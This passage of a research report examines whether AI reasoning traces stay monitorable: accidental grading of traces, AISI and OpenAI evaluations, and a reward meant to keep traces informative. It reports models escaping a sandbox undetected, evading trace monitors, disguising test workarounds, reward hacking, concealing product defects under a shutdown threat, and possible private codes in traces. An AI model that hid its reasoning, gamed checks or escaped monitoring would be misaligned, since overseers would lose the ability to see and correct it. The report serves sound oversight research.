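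Redwood describes a hypothetical case in which 0.1% of the affected traces mentioned that the model wanted power, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 attempts per million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Over a long run, the model could learn to leave such goals out of its traces without otherwise changing them, and the monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed talk of power-seeking or something similarly concerning. Even then, the traces would probably still show when the model was about to do damage, but researchers would have lost evidence about what it wanted.

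OpenAI staff told Redwood that this scenario was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. The investigation therefore depends partly on trusting OpenAI. According to the reviewer, it would not convince anyone who assumed the company was reporting selectively.

### Repeated exposure at Anthropic

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on Anthropic's risk reports and system cards to describe a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning traces to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the post, apparently from Anthropic, the error was limited to three kinds of training environment: operating a computer through its graphical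 interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

A separate, earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen traces from Claude Opus 4, but apparently because Anthropic had no clear position on whether to avoid it.

Redwood's main criticism is about process. Once Anthropic knew of the earlier error in Opus 4.6, it should have changed its procedures so that the same kind of mistake couldn't recur. Redwood speculates that many groups were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of them contain a trace, the chance of finding at least one is

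1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰

or more than 99.9%. This works only if the person reading them knows that traces shouldn't be there. For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, the same audit has only about a 1% chance of success, and a 95% chance would take roughly 30,000 examples. An automatic check could cover more ground by changing the trace, leaving everything else alone and seeing whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that building a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of weeks.

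In Anthropic's defense, Redwood notes that the company disclosed the errors voluntarily and that its risk report did not rely much on monitoring reasoning traces, so protecting them wasn't a top priority. Redwood also thinks that Anthropic takes more care with the parts of its safety plan that matter more to it, and that the models weren't very dangerous. But it worries that similar mistakes will become more likely and more harmful as companies hand more of AI development over to AI systems.

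The 8% figure doesn't show that Anthropic's accident did more damage than OpenAI's. The damage depends on how much the traces affected the graders' scores and how much RL each model went through. For example, a grader that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total may ignore the trace even when it is there.

### Why Claude's traces may reveal less

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's post, thinks Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He guesses that this is largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimized against the trace, but that the accidents aren't the main cause.

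In this view, the main cause is that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning block and its answer, and sometimes thinks in the answer. Training has to grade answers, so it also grades that thinking, and the resulting habits could spread to the reasoning block even if no grader reads that block. The examples used to start a model's reasoning training may also contribute if they show a model that has clearly worked something out but doesn't mention it. Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh saw a mild version of this when they fine-tuned models on edited traces that never discussed the instructions they followed.

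Greenblatt expects all of this to affect what a model tends to write down when it doesn't need to more than its ability to do complicated reasoning without writing it down. That fits the persona experiment, where monitorability fell least on problems that required a trace. But the guess about Anthropic's training is based on a comparison between companies. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free from training pressure, and OpenAI later disclosed its own accident.

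Redwood's review of that accident also warns against focusing too much on graders that read traces. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, which could pass on less revealing reasoning, and training on answers can also affect the traces. Either could plausibly matter more than grading 1.5% of attempts. If so, traces could become much less revealing even if a company never let graders read them.

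### A wider decline

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) predicted that the foundations of AI oversight would erode without effective intervention. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026 with the full results from Taylor and colleagues, reports that this erosion is under way.

In one experiment, AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach) while a monitor read only their actions, not their reasoning traces. According to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly every escape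 that required the most complicated actions.

The monitor had no access to the reasoning traces, so less revealing traces can't explain this result. Part of the overall decline in monitorability must therefore have other causes, such as models being better at making harmful actions look routine.

Developers have also reported declines in monitorability. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the most detailed evidence, comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of its figures come from AISI's pre-release tests.

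| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved half the time without a trace, in minutes of human work (AISI) | 3.6 | 30.9 |
| Traces that followed an instruction about their content or form (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same ability on CoT-Control, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberately failed questions that a trace monitor caught, when the model had instructions to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

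AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate its result. AISI also made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability, because it couldn't run the tests in which a model acts as an agent.

OpenAI's tests that didn't tell the models to hide anything are more relevant to ordinary use. Astra's traces were less revealing than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often left the reasoning block empty or nearly empty. When both models ran at medium effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra's traces were as long as Sol's.

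Some of the difference remained when traces of equal length were compared. In one set of health questions, an addition to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its traces contained what looked like independent arguments for them. On programming tasks that were impossible to do honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more often wrote that it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI did not consider Astra's wording proof of deliberate obfuscation.

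On the same health questions, however, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that ignored the trace did better with Astra. Astra also failed to hide reasoning that it needed. When OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a hard mathematics problem during a programming task, a monitor that could see everything caught it every time. These problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity still seems to hold for long calculations.

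Astra sometimes changed its reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. Astra rarely attacked a decoy unprompted, so OpenAI instructed it to. With that instruction alone, the trace monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added only a notice that a monitor was reading the traces, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no trace, though a monitor that also saw the actions still caught them all. In a test where Astra deliberately failed exam questions, a similar notice made no clear difference. Astra became hard to catch in that test only when OpenAI told it to evade the monitor.

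### Causes other than supervised reasoning

The decline could have happened even if no developer had graded a trace. Pachocki and the team at OpenAI found that models reason better without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so it falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Lowering it is the basic aim of pretraining, so models would come to depend less on their traces even without safety fine-tuning.

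Some changes to the architecture also helped models reason without writing a reasoning trace. Redwood Research (2026) treats this as a separate threat, because a model that can pass information through its internal activations for many steps doesn't have to write it down as text. Neither do agents that send one another activations instead of messages. Redwood wants companies to report how far their architectures allow either, and to have outsiders verify those reports.

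Astra's traces may be shorter because the model is more capable, or because training rewarded brevity to save money. Rewarding brevity would itself be a form of process supervision. RL and training on other models' outputs can both increase controllability, and neither requires a grader that reads traces.

The results are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one AISI test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model that suspects a test may reason differently in its trace than it would in ordinary use, so the tests could make traces look more or less informative than they usually are.

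### Why these cases can't isolate a cause

To measure how grading the traces affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, researchers would need a second copy trained with the same data, architecture and RL, but with the traces hidden from every grader. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5.4 Instant. Doing it for its larger models would presumably cost much more, and Redwood's post on Anthropic describes no such rerun for Claude. Measuring monitorability before and after the affected stage is a weaker substitute, because everything else in that stage also changes the model. For example, if ordinary RL raised the score and the grading lowered it by the same amount, the score would stay constant.

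Comparing one release with the next provides even weaker evidence. OpenAI reports changes to Astra's alignment training, from the makeup of its pretraining data to the grading during RL, as well as added training against jailbreaks. Astra behaves better than Sol in most of OpenAI's alignment tests but is harder to monitor. The comparison doesn't show whether any of the changes that improved Astra's behavior also made its traces less revealing.

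The tests can also miss a real effect. Suppose 1 trace in 1,000 mentions a goal that would worry an overseer, and training removes all such mentions. Even before that training, a test with 1,000 traces would have a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding none, so finding none afterwards is little evidence that training removed them. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3,000 traces, assuming the test situations prompt such mentions as often as the training situations did.

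A capable model may also be able to influence the measurement. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable on the impossible programming tasks, the monitor caught fewer of its hacks than when OpenAI prompted it to be more monitorable. The same instructions made little difference to Sol. Astra couldn't raise its score above its normal level when asked, which is some evidence that its ordinary results aren't inflated. But a model that lowered its monitorability only outside of tests would get the same score as one that never did.

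## Can reasoning be trained without losing what it reveals?

GPT-6 Astra's traces became less revealing even though OpenAI is fairly confident that grading put no significant pressure on them directly. Keeping traces hidden from graders may therefore not be enough to keep the traces informative. Developers and researchers disagree about what else to do, especially about whether to train the traces deliberately.

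### Whether to train traces at all

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the trace, because monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered (quoted in a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*). Three months later, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on traces that discuss OpenAI's policies. OpenAI now has the narrower aim of keeping graders from scoring traces during RL.

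OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes preserving monitorability as a core research goal but also calls for auditing methods that don't rely on the trace alone. The company is investigating ways to train for monitorability without encouraging obfuscation. It says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds another way to show that good behavior carries over to new situations.

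The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that developers should, all else equal, avoid training traces to "look nice." It also declines to recommend publishing traces, because publication would give developers a reason to tidy them up. But it says these are only some of many considerations, and it allows for process supervision even though this could make monitoring less effective.

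In an online discussion of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, a commenter who apparently works at Google DeepMind still favored judging the process in RL. The commenter recalled that perhaps five to ten of the thousands of employees there had favored this for safety reasons.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Usman Anwar and three co-authors, proposes a separate stage of training to make traces informative. Ordinary training shapes traces to help produce well-rewarded answers, and nothing in it preserves information that only a monitor needs. The added stage rewards traces for being informative about the answer, whatever the answer is. A developer could instead reward traces that lead a monitor to the right verdict, but would then need to know in advance which behavior to look for.

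### How the reward works

The model writes several traces for one prompt, each followed by its own answer. It then calculates how probable each answer would have been after each of the traces. A trace earns a positive reward if its own answer is more probable after it than after the group's traces on average:

rᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) · [ log p(yᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) · Σₖ p(yᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here n is the number of traces, |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and the sum includes the answer's own trace. The average of the bracketed term over many attempts estimates the conditional mutual information between trace and answer, which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer once the prompt is known.

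Suppose the model writes two traces in response to the request for a way into a neighbor's email account. In one, it notes that nobody has agreed to this and refuses. In the other, it assumes that the neighbor gave permission and helps. The example treats each answer as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple, and the probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Probability after its own trace | Probability after the other trace | Average | Reward |
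|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | log(0.9/0.55) ≈ 0.49 |
| Help | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | log(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.58 |

Both traces get a reward, and the one that leads to the harmful answer gets slightly more, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is better. Now suppose that trace had also argued for refusing, and the model had helped anyway. Helping would have had a probability of 0.1 after either trace, so the reward would be log(0.1/0.1) = 0, which is less than the model gets when the trace reveals its decision to help.

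Purely performative reasoning also gets no reward, because the model refuses with the same probability after every trace. Reasoning that determines the answer gets no reward either if every trace in the group supports the same answer.

Real answers are long texts, so a trace can also earn reward by predicting how the model will phrase its answer. In February 2026 Anwar and colleagues had split the total into two parts:

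I(answer; trace | prompt) = I(property; trace | prompt) + I(answer; trace | property, prompt)

The property is whatever the monitor is meant to detect, such as whether a program is a hack. The last term covers everything else about the answer, including its wording, and training could raise the total by raising only that term. They proved that a trace can't help a monitor unless it carries some information about the answer, but that this isn't sufficient. A trace that rationalizes a decision already made, or copies part of the answer, also carries information about the answer.

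The experiments were more encouraging than the proof. Adding this reward prevented obfuscation in the runs where a bonus for looking honest had made traces less revealing. It also kept traces about as monitorable as a comparison reward did that used the true labels to check the monitor's judgments.

### Weak traces and private codes

*Monitorability Is Trainable* adds two safeguards to the February reward. One caps the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, because an average can rise when already informative traces become more so, which does little for an overseer worried about the others. With the cap, roughly the top quarter of traces receive the same reward, and training works mainly on the rest.

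The other safeguard concerns what a trace means. The probabilities in the formula are the model's own, not a human reader's. A model could earn a high reward by opening its trace with "Well" whenever it was going to help and with "So" whenever it was going to refuse. To discourage such codes, the researchers limit how far the answers that follow a given trace may drift from those of the starting model, q:

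χ² = Σ_y [p(y | x, z) − q(y | x, z)]² / q(y | x, z)

Suppose the starting model helps 10% of the time after a given trace and refuses otherwise. Training that raises this to 20% gives a χ² of about 0.11, and training that raises it to 50% gives about 1.78. The main experiments allowed an average χ² of between 0.4 and 1, so giving many traces a new meaning would quickly reach that limit.

The reward updates only the trace's tokens, and the limit applies only to the answer's tokens. The model can still change how often it writes each kind of trace, so its behavior can change too. The researchers call the result revelation if the model behaves as before but its trace now shows that behavior, and replacement if the model switches to a different trace that leads to different behavior. The reward is the same for both.

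### Repairing damaged traces

The researchers first damaged models in three ways and then tried to repair them. In one test, they trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Guan and colleagues had found that longer traces are typically more monitorable. Consistent with this, when a judge model scored each trace for coverage and legibility, the combined score on held-out questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

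The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. When the researchers counted only the worst of four traces per question, it recovered 60.8%. It recovered less of the loss on subjects outside the training data: 42.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and 23.6% on competition mathematics.

Recovering 56.3% of the loss adds only about 0.18 points on a four-point scale. Two other judge models found nearly the same gain. A control that simply rewarded longer traces was also competitive here, so much of the recovery may come from writing longer traces. One of the paper's examples suggests how a score can rise without the decision changing. Both the compressed and the repaired model correctly pick the one true statement about neural networks from a list of ten. The compressed model says that many of the others are false, while the repaired model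 adds a few words on most of them. Nothing in the example suggests that the added checks affected the choice.

The results on reward hacking are harder to attribute to length. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming tasks to pass the visible tests while evading a monitor that read its trace. They counted a program as a hack if it passed those tests but failed a hidden one. Then they repaired the model with the full method, with parts of it, or with a reward for length alone.

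| Training after the damage | Tokens per trace | Hacks | Correct programs | Hacks the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 237 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for length only | 233 | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Without the cap on high rewards | 182 | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| Without the limit on changed meanings | 359 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

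Traces of almost the same length revealed far less when training had rewarded only length. After the repair, the share of all attempts that were hacks the monitor missed fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model hacked less often. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks.

The full method also doesn't have the best detection score. Its g-mean² is about 0.36, compared with about 0.44 for the version without the limit on changed meanings. But only 31% of that version's attempts were hacks or correct programs, so most evidently failed even the visible tests. The safeguards mainly preserved the model's ability to program and kept false alarms rare.

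To see where the extra correct programs came from, the researchers had one version of the model write code from the other version's traces. Most of the gain came from the traces. The damaged model could already write correct code after an honest trace but rarely wrote one. This fits the idea that training replaced the model's reasoning better than the idea that it revealed reasoning the model was already doing.

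The last repair used a model that had learned from documents to obfuscate its reasoning, following the recipe of Haskins, Chughtai and Engels. Synthetic documents first taught gpt-oss-120b to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that reads its traces and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor finds reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of obfuscated reasoning. The model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about a defective product, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After 700 steps of the new training, the model denied the defect in 24.5% of these conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. Undetected denials therefore fell from about a third of the conversations to under 2%, while the traces hardly changed in length. When training rewarded only length, the traces grew to three times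 that length, but the share of denials the monitor caught did not rise, and the model refused to answer in about two thirds of the conversations.

### Predicting unsafe answers

The test closest to safety fine-tuning started from an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers trained a separate copy on the prompts from each of three benchmarks of harmful requests, without example refusals or rewards for safe answers. A monitor then read part of a reasoning trace and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

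| Benchmark | Unsafe answers, before and after | Tokens per trace, before and after | Monitor's balanced accuracy, before and after | The same after a reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7%, 19.0% | 482, 429 | 63.8%, 74.6% | 58.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1%, 22.4% | 487, 461 | 68.1%, 73.4% | 64.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9%, 22.8% | 484, 476 | 64.5%, 69.8% | 61.4% |

The length control is weak in this test because the model had to stop thinking at 500 tokens and was already close to that limit. Traces became shorter while predictions improved, which is better evidence against length as the explanation. A probe on the model's activations also improved on all three benchmarks.

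However, when the researchers cut traces short and measured how the outcome changed, they found no increase in the traces' influence on the answers on these benchmarks, although they did find one for the programming and customer-support models. Instead, fewer partial traces contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that the model then didn't carry out. The monitor therefore saw fewer misleading plans, which can happen without the reasoning having more influence on the answers.

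### When ordinary RL makes traces more revealing

Monitorability sometimes rises during RL even when the reward doesn't target it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) by RL on tasks with checkable answers, rewarding only correctness and format. In most of their tests, the prompt contained a hint, and a monitor had to tell from the trace whether the hint had influenced the answer.

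The result depended heavily on the training data. Within the first 300 steps, g-mean² rose by up to 0.17 with training on instruction-following tasks and 0.15 with a mixture of instruction-following, mathematics, code and science, but only 0.06 with science alone. Each gain is measured from the starting score to the best score in that period, so chance variation inflates it somewhat. Later training usually added little, and with mathematics alone it lowered the score. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on science made its traces less revealing on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance.

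Adding instruction-following data raised the larger model's peak score from 0.54 to 0.63 and the smaller one's from 0.42 to 0.50. Putting that data in a separate stage at the end gave slightly higher scores (0.64 and 0.57), though those models also trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800. Skill at following instructions did not by itself predict monitorability.

Problem difficulty also affected the smaller model's average score, which was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. When Xiong and colleagues allowed longer responses during training, the average fell from 0.36 to 0.29. This is compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding that longer traces reveal more, because that study varied how long a model reasoned after its training was finished.

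It is less clear that the traces became better evidence of how the models decide. The more monitorable versions tended to have more predictable outputs and to attend more to the prompt, and their answers tended to attend less to the trace. Since the hints were in the prompt, a model that attends closely to the prompt may do well on the test without relying on its reasoning, and Xiong and colleagues warn of a false sense of monitorability. They also swapped the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. Versions of the larger model that scored well on one test usually scored well on the other, but this was less consistent for the smaller model.

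A developer might therefore gain some monitorability simply by choosing varied data of moderate difficulty. But these models were small, and OpenAI saw Astra's controllability rise during RL at a far larger scale.

### What an informative trace can leave out

A trace can predict an action perfectly without revealing the reason for it. Suppose an agent deletes a log file after writing either "Delete the log to free up disk space" or "Delete the log so that nobody sees the error." If deletion is almost certain after either trace, both earn the same reward, whichever motive is true. Adding the true motive to a trace that already determines the action can't raise the reward either. The method therefore offers little protection in cases like Redwood's hypothetical one, where training removes rare mentions of a desire for power and leaves the rest of the trace unchanged.

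The formula also gives a trace no credit for reporting an influence when the prompt has already settled the answer. If a hint makes the model choose option B after every trace, each trace earns 0, whether or not it mentions the hint. Failing to mention the hint is the kind of omission that Anthropic found in its experiments with hints. gpt-oss-20b was tested on ethical judgments with a cue that favored one answer, but the test measured whether the reasoning affected the answer, not whether the trace mentioned the cue. After training, 32% of traces contained at least one passage that shifted the answer, up from 24%, but the margins of error overlap widely.

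Another gap is that the method could help preserve codes the model already uses, even though it discourages new ones. The limit on changed meanings compares the model with its own starting point. If an earlier stage of training has taught the model to write "R" for heads, as in the coin-flip experiment, its traces already predict its answers well, and the limit discourages changing what "R" means.

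### Training the trace in order to protect it

The method also puts the kind of direct pressure on the trace that Korbak and colleagues warned about. Unlike a penalty on bad thoughts, it doesn't use a grader that reads the trace, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor notices. The researchers see it as an addition to keeping graders away from traces.

But rewarding predictability still puts pressure on the reasoning, and it may remove things an overseer would want to see, such as the abandoned plans to comply with harmful requests. These plans mislead a monitor that predicts the answer, but they may be the most useful lines in the trace for someone who wants to know what the model is inclined to do. The results don't show whether the model stopped considering those plans or only stopped writing them down.

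Any training on traces might also teach a model to control them, as training on personas did. The researchers tested this on the compressed model with OpenAI's CoT-Control benchmark. After an adjustment for trace length, the model followed 6.1% of instructions about its reasoning before the repair and between 6.0% and 7.0% after it. The original model had followed 3.2%, so compression roughly doubled the figure, and making the traces informative again did not lower it.

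The researchers do not establish whether the gains survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion. Their method also needs more compute for agents that take many steps, because it has to sample and score alternatives along the way.
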